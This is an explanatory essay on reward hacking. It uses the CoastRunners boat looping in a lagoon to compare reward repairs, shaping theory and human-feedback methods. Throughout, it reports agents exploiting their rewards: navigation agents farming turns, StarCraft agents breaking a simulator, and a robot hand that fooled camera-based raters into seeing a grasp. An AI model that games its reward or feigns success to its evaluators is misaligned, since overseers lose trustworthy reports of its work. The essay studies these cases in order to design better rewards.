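Circling in the lagoon differs from most of these exploits because it breaks no rule of the game. The boat doesn't read a hidden answer or alter the scoring code. A model that has learned not to cheat might not classify circling as cheating, especially if someone has asked for the highest score. Low hacking rates on programming tasks are therefore weak evidence that such a model would leave the lagoon.

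A model that was asked to win the race and could steer well enough would probably finish. It would have no reason to want the points in the lagoon, and it wouldn't face the repeated failures that seem to encourage hacking on hard tasks. If someone asked for points instead, circling would be a sensible response, and a stronger model would be more likely to do it because it could work out that the loop scores more than the course.

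OpenAI did neither of these things in 2016. It trained the agent on the score, and understanding racing offers the least protection under that kind of training. An agent that knew about racing might start out on the course and take longer to discover the lagoon. But if it strayed in and hit a few targets, training would start to favor circling, and without a strong enough penalty for changing its behavior, it would probably end up circling too. The 2016 agent's ignorance of racing may explain why it didn't avoid circling at first, but the score better explains why it continued.

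## Changing the score so that looping does not pay

Understanding what a race is does little to stop an agent from looping if its trainers keep rewarding the score, so the natural remedy is to change the score. Designers have several standard ways to do this, which can be compared using the lagoon model and the same invented numbers as before. The course takes 100 seconds and yields 200 points, and circling in the lagoon yields 3 points a second. With a limit of 200 seconds and no discounting, a boat that races at once earns 200 points, a boat that circles until time runs out earns 590, and a boat that circles for 100 seconds and then finishes earns 500.

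### A bonus for finishing

A finish bonus above 90 points makes it worth leaving the lagoon eventually. But no bonus is large enough to make racing immediately the best strategy, because the boat can circle first and still collect the bonus.

A stronger learner is more likely to find this plan, which depends on tracking the time. A weaker learner might start racing early in training and never discover that it could circle first, or it might stay in the lagoon because the bonus is too far away to affect its training.

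*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) describes an OpenAI benchmark built from levels of the Sonic the Hedgehog platform games. Agents received a bonus for completing a level, but the paper warns in a footnote that discounting might prevent them from making use of such a distant reward. One of the agents had a discount factor of 0.99 and acted about 15 times a second, so a bonus 20 seconds away counted for about 5 percent of its value.

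Their bonus also shrank with time, from 1,000 points for reaching the end instantly to zero after about five minutes. A shrinking bonus improves on a fixed one if it shrinks fast enough. A boat in the lagoon earns 3 points for every second it delays, so the bonus has to fall by more than 3 points a second for circling before finishing to lower its score. A bonus that falls steadily to zero at 200 seconds has to start above 780 points for the boat that races at once to outscore the boat that never leaves. At 780, the racing boat would collect half the bonus, 390 points, and its other 200 points would bring it to 590, level with the boat that never leaves.

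### A price on time

The designer could instead deduct c points for every second until the boat finishes. Racing at once then earns 200 − 100c and circling throughout earns 590 − 200c, so racing scores higher if c is more than 3.9. A 780-point bonus that runs out after 200 seconds also shrinks by 3.9 points per second. The two repairs are equivalent because their scores differ by the same constant for every policy.

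The price that works depends on the time limit. If an episode lasts T seconds, and T is more than 100, racing at once beats circling throughout when

c > (3T − 210) / (T − 100).

That is 3.1 points a second for a limit of 1,000 seconds and 7.5 for a limit of 120. If the limit is 100 seconds, no penalty works, because both boats are penalized for the full 100 seconds and the circling boat has more points. A designer who found a penalty that worked on long episodes and then shortened them to save computing time could bring the looping back.

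A time penalty also works better on a learner with longer foresight. With no time limit and a discount factor of γ per second, a boat at the lagoon does better to leave only if the penalty c is more than 2 + 1/γ⁹⁰ points a second. That threshold is about 4.5 at γ = 0.99 and about 94 with the settings of OpenAI's starter agent. An agent with those settings loses points to the penalty at the same rate on the course as in the lagoon, and it gives almost no weight to the fact that finishing would end the penalty in 90 seconds.

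A large time penalty could reward the boat for ending the episode early. At 4 points a second, even a perfect race earns −200. If the boat could end the episode without finishing the race, for example by sinking, then sinking in the first few seconds would earn more than any race, and a learner that explored widely would probably discover this. OpenAI's boat caught fire and kept scoring, so fire did not end the game.

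### Targets that pay once

If each target gives points only the first time the boat hits it, a boat that never stops circling earns just 50 points: 20 on the way to the lagoon and 30 for the first circle. A boat that makes one circle and then drives the rest of the course earns 230, the highest possible total. A stronger learner would make this detour more reliably, but the detour takes only ten seconds, a much smaller problem than never finishing.

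This repair doesn't reward the boat for crossing the finish line. The model spreads points evenly up to the finish, but a real course has separate targets, so a boat could stop after hitting the last one and score as much as if it had finished. The gridworld boat race showed that when two options score the same, an agent tends to do whichever is easier to learn.

Amodei recalled that the race lasts a few laps, so targets that give points only once per race would give none after the first lap. If the targets instead reset whenever the boat crosses the start line, and some of them are close to the line, the boat could earn points by crossing back and forth. The targets should reset only after the boat completes a lap.

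The agent also has to be able to distinguish targets that still give points from those that don't. A target that has reappeared looks the same as one the boat has never hit, so an agent that sees only the current screen can't do this. The designer would have to remove the used targets, mark them, or give the agent a memory. OpenAI would have found any of this difficult in 2016, because it couldn't change how the game awarded points.

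### Paying for progress

A more direct approach is to give the boat points for distance gained along the course and subtract the same number for distance lost. Suppose the whole course is worth 1,000 points and the targets are worth nothing. A boat that reaches the lagoon has earned 100 points, and circling there adds nothing, because the boat loses on one half of the circle what it gains on the other. Racing at once and circling for 100 seconds before finishing both earn 1,000 points, because progress is worth the same whenever it happens. Discounting or a small time penalty makes racing at once score higher.

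A score that rewards moving toward a goal should also subtract points for moving away from it. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) left out this penalty in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, and their simulated bicycle, which had to balance and reach a goal at the same time, went in circles instead. Suppose, for example, that each meter of approach earned 1 point. A bicycle riding in a circle with a radius of 20 meters, far from the goal, gets 40 meters closer and then 40 meters farther away on each lap. It earns 40 points per lap if only the approach counts, and none if the retreat counts too. The targets in CoastRunners had the same defect, because hitting one earned points and the game subtracted none when it reappeared.

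The progress reward also has to replace the target points. If the designer keeps both, circling before finishing earns 1,500 points, compared with 1,200 for racing at once, so the progress reward has much the same effect as a finish bonus.

| Reward, with a 200-second limit | Race at once | Circle, then finish | Circle throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 200 | 500 | 590 |
| Finish bonus of 100 | 300 | 600 | 590 |
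| Time cost of 4 a second | −200 | −300 | −210 |
| Targets that pay once | 200 | 230 | 50 |
| Progress worth 1,000, no target points | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Progress worth 1,000, plus target points | 1,200 | 1,500 | 690 |

### What potential-based shaping guarantees

Krakovna and colleagues blamed the boat's looping on a shaping reward that was not potential-based, which might suggest that a potential-based one would have prevented it. Whether it would depends on what the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell guarantees. In their safe form, the extra reward F is the discounted change in Φ, the number attached to each state. Over n steps, from state s₀ to state sₙ, the discounted extra rewards add up to

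F₁ + γF₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Fₙ = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, because each is added when the agent arrives and subtracted with the same weight when it leaves. Around a closed loop, where sₙ is the same state as s₀, the total is zero without discounting. With discounting, it is −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s₀), which is a small loss if the potential is positive. In an episode that never ends, the discounted total approaches −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does.

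The extra reward raises or lowers every policy's total by the same amount from a given starting state, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Klassen points out that this holds for all policies, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the extra reward is also nearly optimal without it.

This guarantee is a problem for CoastRunners. If circling earns the most under the game score, it still earns the most after the designer adds a potential-based reward of any size. The extra reward might help an agent early in training learn to follow the course, but a stronger learner would still have an incentive to return to the lagoon.

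Wiewiora's proof in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why. Some learning algorithms keep an estimate of how much reward each action will lead to. Wiewiora showed that such a learner makes the same updates with potential-based shaping as it would without shaping if its initial estimates already included the potential. Shaping therefore only makes the learner's first guess better or worse, and experience gradually corrects that guess.

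*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later extended the theorem by describing every reward change that preserves the best policies in a given task. None of these changes can fix a score that favors circling, because they leave the best policies the same, so the base reward has to be right before they are applied.

The plain progress reward in the table changed the best policy because it breaks the theorem's rule that, without discounting, the potential must be zero in the final state. Under that rule, a boat that has gained 1,000 points of progress would lose them all as it crossed the finish line. If it keeps them, progress becomes part of the goal instead of just guidance. A designer should take the points back if they trust the base reward, but let the boat keep them if they want to replace a faulty score.

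A mistake in how the score handles the end of an episode can reward the boat for not finishing. Suppose a designer uses a formula that looks like the safe one and takes the progress points back at the finish line, but forgets to do so when time runs out. A boat that finishes loses 1,000 points at the line, while a boat that waits just in front of it until the time limit keeps nearly all of them.

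### A navigation reward that agents learned to farm

A reward that seems to track progress can still encourage looping. *OVRL-v2* (Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) trained agents to move through simulated buildings to the place where a given photograph was taken. An agent could step forward, turn 30 degrees or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within a meter of the right place. The reward, taken from earlier work, gave 5 points for stopping there, 5 more for facing the right way, and small amounts for getting closer. Within a meter of the goal, the agent also gained reward for turning toward it and lost reward for turning away.

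Outside that meter, turning did not change the score. The agent learned to enter the zone, turn to face the goal, leave, turn around and come back in, without ever ending the episode. Turning from facing directly away to facing the goal earned about 3.1 points, so four such turns would earn more than the 10 points for stopping correctly. The penalty for each step was only 0.01 points, and an episode could last 1,000 steps.

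Yadav and colleagues repaired the reward by treating the agent as if it faced directly away from the goal whenever it was outside the zone. The agent still earned reward for turning toward the goal but lost that reward when it left the zone, so a full circuit added up to zero. Their formula leaves out the discount factor, so the theorem covers it exactly only for an agent that doesn't discount future reward, but the farming still stopped.

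With the original reward, the agent began farming after 300 million steps. Its training reward rose sharply while its success rate on new buildings fell. At its best point in training, this agent had a success rate of 76.5 percent, compared with 82 percent for the agent trained on the repaired reward at its own best point. These figures therefore understate how badly the first agent did once it had learned to farm.

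The repair barely changed a smaller agent's success rate, which went from 60.6 to 59.9 percent, although the agent took more direct routes. Yadav and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers missed the flaw because it shows up only in large enough experiments. They didn't test whether the larger network, its pretraining on images or the long training run exposed it. Still, a reward that had seemed to work for earlier agents failed when a more capable one trained on it for long enough.

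### Racing cars and their penalties

Sony's agents for the Gran Turismo racing games provide the best practical evidence about progress rewards. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) rewarded a simulated car for the distance it gained along the center line of the track. Rewarding lap time directly would have given the agent feedback only once per lap, with little indication of which actions helped. The agent beat the best human lap in all three combinations of car and track, each of which had between 28,000 and 52,000 human competitors.

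The progress reward alone was not enough for this. Without a penalty for touching walls, the car didn't brake for sharp bends and scraped along the wall instead. When Fuchs and colleagues tried a fixed penalty for each contact, the car either ignored it or braked fully and stood still, depending on the size of the penalty. They settled on a penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed, so hitting a wall twice as fast quadrupled the penalty.

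The car that stood still was probably at a local optimum. A driver that often hits walls can lose more from the penalty than it gains from progress, in which case stopping raises its score. A driver skilled enough to avoid the walls scores more than it would by standing still, so a learner that explored enough to gain that skill should start driving again.

It is less clear whether a stronger learner would hit the walls more or less often. Fuchs and colleagues attributed the lack of braking to discounting, since braking reduces progress now and a crash reduces it later. If so, an agent with longer foresight should crash less. But *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which used the same form of reward, explains the penalty as a way to prevent the agent from saving time by hitting walls. If hitting a wall is the fastest way around a bend,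 a stronger learner will do it more. Both explanations could be right for different bends.

Later agents needed further penalties. The reward in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) penalizes cutting corners, and this penalty grows with the car's speed and the time it spends with at least three tires outside the track limits. The reward also penalizes touching walls and steering inconsistently.

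Racing against opponents complicates the reward further. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) introduced an agent called GT Sophy. According to *Fast and Daring Wins the Race*, a summary of that work, the agent earned reward for traveling and for gaining ground on opponents. It lost reward for skidding, touching a wall, leaving the course, colliding with an opponent or letting one gain ground, with extra penalties for typical at-fault collisions. Without the penalty for losing ground, a car could loop by letting a rival past and overtaking it again for more reward, much as the bicycle earned reward by turning back toward its goal.

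The cars did race, and most of these penalties dealt with ways of racing that the designers didn't want, so the penalties don't mean that progress was the wrong thing to reward. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen et al., 2026) explicitly separates the task from driving style by keeping the task reward fixed and adding adjustable weights for style. One style term penalized the car for wearing out its tires. When the researchers made its weight negative, the car learned to slide through corners. A secondary term can evidently change the driving a great deal, so designers should choose even the small weights with care.

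### When the game itself has holes

An agent can exploit a progress reward if the game fails to enforce its own rules. In the Sonic benchmark, a level was worth 9,000 points, spread evenly over the horizontal distance to its end. OpenAI found that one agent had learned to slip through walls, which let it move farther right and score more. The flaw was in the game, since the reward measured distance correctly. Some people wouldn't call this a failure, because human speedrunners use similar tricks.

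A boat could do something similar if the program measures progress from the nearest point on the center line. Where two stretches of the course run side by side, a boat that strayed from the earlier stretch toward the later one could get credit for the distance between them without traveling it. The designer can prevent this by placing checkpoints along the course and counting progress only if the boat passes them in order.

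Penalizing lost distance can also discourage moves that the agent needs to make. One Sonic level forces the player to go left for a while, and an average player takes 20 to 30 seconds to get past the detour. Nichol and colleagues therefore rewarded their agents only for moving beyond the farthest point reached so far in the episode, so the agents could go back without a penalty but got no reward for covering the same ground again. This considerably improved their Rainbow agent. Even so, the best average score was about 3,100, compared with 7,400 for people, so many attempts must have ended well short of the finish.

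The StarCraft agents that repeatedly attacked regenerating shields for points also had a one-sided reward, which added points for damage but subtracted none when the shields regrew. A designer could have removed the loop by subtracting those points, so that a cycle of damage and recovery added up to zero.

That wouldn't have prevented the other StarCraft exploit, in which the agents broke the simulator. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the rewards were going up and training seemed to be going well. When the team watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to leave the area where the simulator let them control their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought fairly well. The designers fixed this by changing the rules at the boundary.

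Dharna and colleagues place this exploit after the shield repair, but Foerster recalls it from the first experiments, which used no shaping reward. If Foerster's memory is right, the case is evidence that an agent can earn a sensible reward for winning without learning to fight, when something else in the simulator can win for it. It would not then support the claim that closing one loophole pushes agents to find another.

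### A reward for CoastRunners

The most promising reward for the boat combines new progress with a small time cost and gives no points for targets:

reward = 1,000 × (new progress, as a share of the race) − (seconds elapsed)

New progress is distance beyond the farthest point the boat has reached, measured through checkpoints it must pass in order. The count continues across laps, so the second lap earns as much as the first. The time penalty applies until the boat finishes or time runs out. The agent also needs to see how far it has got, for example as a number on the screen, because otherwise two situations that look identical could earn different rewards.

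Klassen describes a similar arrangement, in which an agent on a grid has to collect numbered flags in order. The program records how many flags the agent has collected, and the potential depends on that number and the distance to the goal, so the agent gains nothing by returning to a flag it has already collected.

In the lagoon model, the new reward puts the boat's options in a sensible order.

| What the boat does in 200 seconds | Total reward |
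|---|---|
| Races at once | 900 |
| Makes one circle in the lagoon, then races | 890 |
| Circles for 100 seconds, then finishes | 800 |
| Drives half the course and stops | 300 |
| Circles throughout | −100 |
| Never leaves the start | −200 |

Racing scores highest at every discount factor and every time limit long enough to reach the lagoon. From the lagoon on, the racing boat gains 9 points a second while the circling boat loses 1, so even a short-sighted agent has an immediate reason to keep racing. A distant finish bonus would not give it that reason. The time penalty is also small enough that a boat making reasonable progress gains nothing by ending the episode early.

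Amodei recalled that the targets give the boat turbo. If so, an agent rewarded for progress would still have a reason to hit the ones that help it around the course, even if they earned no points. It might circle once in the lagoon if the extra speed made up for the lost time, as a good human racer would.

A designer who wants to keep the target points should give them a low weight. One circle earns 30 target points and takes 10 seconds, so at any weight above a third, circling before finishing scores more than going straight to the finish. To test a learner against this threshold, researchers could use the method of Capobianco and colleagues to train one agent on a range of weights and see where it starts to circle. A strong learner should start close to the threshold, while a weak one might start only at a much higher weight or never.

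With this reward, a stronger learner should race faster. Judging by the Gran Turismo agents' penalties, it would probably also cut corners, bounce off walls and ram other boats wherever that saves time. If the designers object, they can penalize this behavior, preferably with penalties that grow with speed, since the fixed wall penalty worked badly.

### Checks before training

Designers can find many of these problems before training by writing down a range of routes, including bad ones, and using arithmetic to check that the reward ranks them correctly. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, automated a similar check because training a full GT Sophy agent takes about ten days. They had a language model write candidate reward functions, then compared each one with earlier judgments about which of two stretches of driving was better. A candidate's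 score is the number of judgments it agrees with minus the number it disagrees with, divided by the total, so one that agrees with 8 out of 10 scores 0.6. They trained agents only with the highest-scoring candidates.

Ma and colleagues compared the average reward per step, because their stretches of driving differed in length. For the boat, comparing averages could miss a loop that earns less per second than racing but lasts longer. In the version of the lagoon where a circle earns 15 points, circling for 200 seconds earns 305 points and racing earns 200 points. The designer should compare totals over whole episodes, using the time limit and discount factor planned for training.

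The designer can next check for closed circuits whose total reward is positive. This involves representing the course as a network of short stretches, each with its reward, and using the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, to detect such circuits. The network must also include anything else that affects the reward, such as which targets have already given theirs. This check would have caught the loop in the lagoon, the bicycle's circles and the turning trick in the navigation task.

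Designers should also list every way an episode can end and compare the reward for each with the reward for finishing. This would reveal whether a boat gains reward by sinking, or keeps its progress points only if it waits for the time limit.

Even experts miss such errors. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight simple sanity checks and found flaws in nearly all the reward functions they examined from earlier research on self-driving cars.

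Researchers need to do a trial run with the strongest learner they can train and watch it play, because they can't find some holes in the game by arithmetic, such as a boat being able to pass through a wall. The trial should be long, since the navigation agent took 300 million steps to start farming its reward. Researchers should record the finishing time and the distance covered separately from the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the boat finishes less often, they should stop the run and look for the exploit before starting the real training.

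## Learning the goal from people instead of the score

Anyone who writes a reward by hand has to foresee how an agent might exploit it. Clark and Amodei ended OpenAI's 2016 post with three ways to avoid some of that work. The agent could copy human players, people could judge its runs, or the agent could infer a "common sense" reward from many similar games. They warned that these methods might have shortcomings, but gave examples only for the third. Amodei and others found weaknesses in the first two over the next two years, when they tried them on games.

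### Copying human players

To copy human players, researchers would record people playing CoastRunners and store each screen with the keys the player was pressing. They would train a network to predict the keys from the screen, then let it steer the boat. This training doesn't use the score, so the agent gets no reward for hitting the targets in the lagoon. Clark and Amodei expected such an agent to finish the course because the vast majority of people would try to.

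Whether an agent trained to copy human players would loop depends on the players' instructions. People playing for points might find the lagoon themselves, and an agent that copied them well would circle there too. If the recordings show racing, a stronger learner should copy the racing more closely and have no incentive to loop.

An agent that learns by copying a demonstrator can't be much better than the demonstrator. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) make this point in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, and add that the demonstrator has to know how to do the task. Copying can also be fragile, because when the boat drifts off the usual line, the agent sees screens that nobody recorded. Ibarz and colleagues found a similar problem by accident. They had blacked out the score on the screen, and a small mismatch between the recordings and the live game cut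 their agent's scores to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

### Choosing between two clips

A person can recognize good driving without being able to demonstrate it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues turned such judgments into a reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Applied to the boat, their method would start with the agent driving almost at random. A program would show a person two clips of its driving, each lasting one to two seconds, and the person would pick the better one, call a tie or skip the pair. A second neural network, the reward model, would learn to predict these choices by giving each moment of play a number. The agent would train on those numbers instead of the score, and its new driving would supply the next clips.

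The reward model turns its numbers into a predicted choice with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. Suppose a clip of the boat heading down the course totals 2 and a clip of it turning in the lagoon totals 1. The model then predicts that people will choose the first clip 73 percent of the time. If they actually choose it 90 percent of the time, training widens the gap from 1 to about 2.2.

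Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human comparisons for each Atari game and 700 for most of their simulated robots. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so even the longest experiments needed about five hours of human time. The human evaluators saw less than 1 percent of the agent's play.

One of the games was Enduro, in which the player drives a car and tries to overtake others. An agent trained on the game score with A3C learns little because it rarely passes a car by chance. People tended to choose clips that showed any progress toward passing, and the agent trained on their choices did better than the one trained on the score. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) described the result as superhuman but reported that the method failed on Qbert and Breakout.

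Christiano and colleagues then trained an agent to pursue a different goal in Enduro, which rewards overtaking. After about 1,300 comparisons in which people favored staying level with other cars, the agent kept almost exactly even with them for much of the episode. Human choices can therefore replace a game's own goal, as they would have to in CoastRunners.

### When the judging stops

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It played very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. This loop was much like the boat's, even though nobody had written a faulty score for the agent.

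The early clips showed little skilled play because the agent still played badly. As it improved, it reached situations that nobody had judged, and the reward model had to extrapolate. Leike, Martic and Legg explain that the model can overestimate the reward in these situations, which gives the agent an incentive to seek them out.

Ibarz and colleagues tested this more directly on nine Atari games. Their agent first copied human demonstrations, then trained on a reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them simulated from the game score. It beat pure imitation in seven games. In Enduro, though, the demonstrations lowered the agent's score. The human player averaged 641 points. An agent that used both demonstrations and comparisons scored about 1,200, while one that used only comparisons scored about 1,600.

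Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the predicted reward rose steeply while the game score collapsed. With continued feedback, they saw only temporary drops of this kind.

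An example with invented numbers shows why stronger optimization of a frozen reward model can do harm. Suppose racing is worth 100 points and the reward model values it correctly. A million bad routes are worth 70 points each, and the model's estimates for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 8 points. The highest estimate among 10 bad routes will be about 82 points, and among 1,000 about 96, so a learner that compares only that many will still race. The highest among the full million will be about 109. A learner thorough enough to find that route will stop racing, even though the reward model is no less accurate than before.

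Continued feedback corrects the model where the agent is exploiting it. Once the boat often takes a bad route, raters see clips of it and reject it, and the route's estimated value falls toward 70. In this example, about 88 of the bad routes look better than racing, so in the worst case people would have to reject them one at a time. In a real model, the errors for similar routes are related, so rejecting one route should usually lower the estimates for similar ones too.

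### When people misjudge

More feedback doesn't help if the feedback is wrong. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object while people judged it through a single camera. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. It only had to reach that position once for people to mistake it for a grasp and reward it, so it could learn the behavior without any intent to deceive. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth.

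Dharna and colleagues discuss the hand soon after the boat, to warn against expecting human judgment to solve the problem of faulty scores. The comparison is fair because both agents did well by the measure they trained on, although it is harder to judge success from a camera image than to check whether a boat crossed the finish line.

Human raters can also create loops while trying to help an agent. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, raters favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This produced what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, useless behavior. In Pong and Breakout, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain more reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. The raters had treated hitting the ball as the goal rather than a means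 to it, as CoastRunners' score does with hitting targets.

### A reward inferred from other games

The third remedy is to train a network on many racing games whose rewards researchers trust, so that it learns which on-screen events, such as finishing a race, usually earn reward. Researchers would then run the network on CoastRunners and train the boat using its output as the reward.

Besides the risk of carrying over the wrong penalties, Clark and Amodei pointed out that the inferred reward could be high for screens that correspond to no sensible goal, because neural networks respond strangely to some unusual inputs. A stronger learner would be more likely to find such screens.

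Researchers can now try something similar with vision-language models, which are trained on large collections of images and text. The SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, used Google's Gemini to score videos of an agent playing ASKA, a game the agent had not trained on. Gemini gave each attempt 0 to 100 points, with 50 counting as success. At first the agent succeeded on less than a quarter of the tasks in a fixed set, but after several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, it averaged above 50 on all of them.

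Gemini provided the training reward and also scored these results, so some of the improvement could be play that Gemini wrongly scores as success. In a second, more convincing test, after training on tasks that Gemini had also chosen, the agent followed human instructions much further through the game than before and built a shelter within an hour.

A fixed model can also provide inaccurate rewards. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm to assemble a nut, using only a vision-language model's predictions of whether it had succeeded. The predicted reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The model often predicted success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the object.

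Gumbsch and colleagues reduced these false successes with three to ten demonstrations. A second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, and the researchers kept a new version only if it judged the demonstrations more accurately. Robots trained with the improved judge learned more, including a physical robot that had to put a lid on a pot. The instructions stay fixed while the agent trains, so an exploit that looks unlike anything in the demonstrations could still be counted as a success.

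Racing games are difficult for such judges too. Schmid and Frosio (2026), in *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation*, asked models about quarter-second clips from Trackmania and compared the answers with a person's. They measured F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. ChatGPT-5.4 scored 93 out of 100 on whether the car was moving forward and 70 on whether it was hitting a barrier. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 95 and 39 on the same questions.

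The scores for moving forward are less impressive than they look. The car was moving forward in about 87 percent of the frames, so a judge that always answered yes would also score 93. The question would also be of little use for CoastRunners, because a boat circling in the lagoon is moving forward nearly all the time.

Larger reward models are not necessarily more reliable. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models of the kind developers use to train language models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. Each test pair contained a sound answer and a flawed one, often matched in length and style. The models rated the sound answer higher in 67.5 to 84.1 percent of pairs. The largest model scored 79.9 percent, below one with 8 billion parameters (84.1) and one with 3 billion (82.8).

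Size may still help when other things are equal, since the largest model beat a smaller one from its own family, which scored 70.0 percent. But the differences between families outweighed any benefit from size. The test also used prepared answers, whereas an agent in training would search for whatever its judge overrates and could find worse errors.

### Rewards that language models write

A language model can also write the reward as a short program, which people can read and correct. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write such programs for small grid games. In one game, DoorKey, an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One generated program gave 0.02 points for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5 percent of the time.

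To fix this, they briefly trained an agent on each new reward, then showed the language model the results and a list of common mistakes. A high reward with a success rate below 20 percent triggered a warning about reward hacking. The model could revise its program up to three times before the full training run.

| Average success rate over 10 runs | DoorKey, larger version | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
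| Game's own reward only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Language model's first attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| After diagnosis and revision | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Reward written by a person | 100% | 29.2% |

The gains are large, but the diagnosis explains only part of them. When Wang and colleagues kept the list of common mistakes but left out the specific warnings, success was still 87.6 percent on DoorKey and 70.7 percent on KeyCorridor. In a later comparison, the first attempt and the revised version both started from the same detailed advice. Across three language models and two games, none of the six differences between them was statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests.

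The warning also needs a trustworthy measure of success separate from the reward, such as whether the boat finished the race.

In Gran Turismo, Ma and colleagues had no automatic measure of this kind. They trained agents on several model-written rewards, and a vision-language model compared the agents in pairs, using video and driving data. A person then commented on the winner before the next round. The best agents were competitive with GT Sophy, whose reward took experts a long time to design. This is encouraging for CoastRunners, though a person still checked the driving in every round.

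### Would a few judgments have stopped the boat?

Clark and Amodei thought that "a very small amount of evaluative feedback" might have kept the boat from circling. They suggested judging whole episodes, where the problem is obvious because the boat never finishes the race.

In the lagoon model, learning from the judgments might mean estimating only one number, a penalty of p points for each second in the lagoon. With a 200-second limit, a boat that circles throughout earns 590 − 190p points, and one that circles for 100 seconds and then finishes earns 500 − 100p. Racing straight to the finish earns 200, so it is best whenever p is above 3. A few judgments could be enough to set this penalty if the designer already knows that the lagoon is the problem.

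However, this keeps the rest of the score. If targets elsewhere also reappear, a stronger learner could move to the next-best loop, which someone would also have to judge. Replacing the whole score avoids this problem but takes far more work, judging by the 1,300 comparisons used for driving alongside other cars and the 5,500 for each Atari game.

Short clips would make the raters' job harder. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to judge only what they saw in a clip and to ignore how the agent got there. In the lagoon model, the boat completes about a sixth of a circle in 1.7 seconds, the length of their Atari clips. If the boat hits a target in that time, a rater could reasonably prefer the clip to one of a boat crossing open water. Raters would need longer clips, or instructions to favor progress along the course.

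Raters would also need to see some racing. Once the boat has settled in the lagoon, almost every pair would show two clips of circling, and choosing between them would reveal nothing about the rest of the course. A method from Ibarz and colleagues would help. It automatically pairs clips of the agent's early play with clips of human play and marks the human ones as better, with no extra work from raters.

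A few human judgments would therefore probably have stopped the loop OpenAI saw, as long as people watched whole runs and had some racing to compare with the looping. With a stronger learner, people would have to keep watching as its behavior changed.

Continued feedback would not be enough if people couldn't see the exploit. Suppose the boat used a fault in the game's physics to gain speed, and this looked like skillful cornering. Raters would prefer the faster boat, so each judgment would reinforce the exploit. Continued feedback can correct endless rallies in Pong because anyone can see that they lead nowhere. Without the white lines, more feedback would probably have made the robot hand better at appearing to grasp.

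In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that learning from judgments assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They expect more capable agents to be more likely to behave in surprising, unintended ways, although greater capability could also help an agent avoid unsafe situations. For tasks too complex for people to judge alone, they propose training other agents to help evaluate the results.

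A simple aid might be enough for the boat, such as a program that draws its path on a map or flags impossible speeds. But someone has to think of the right check, just as someone had to realize that the raters couldn't judge depth. An assistant agent might notice more, but if it learned from the same raters' judgments, it could miss the same exploits.
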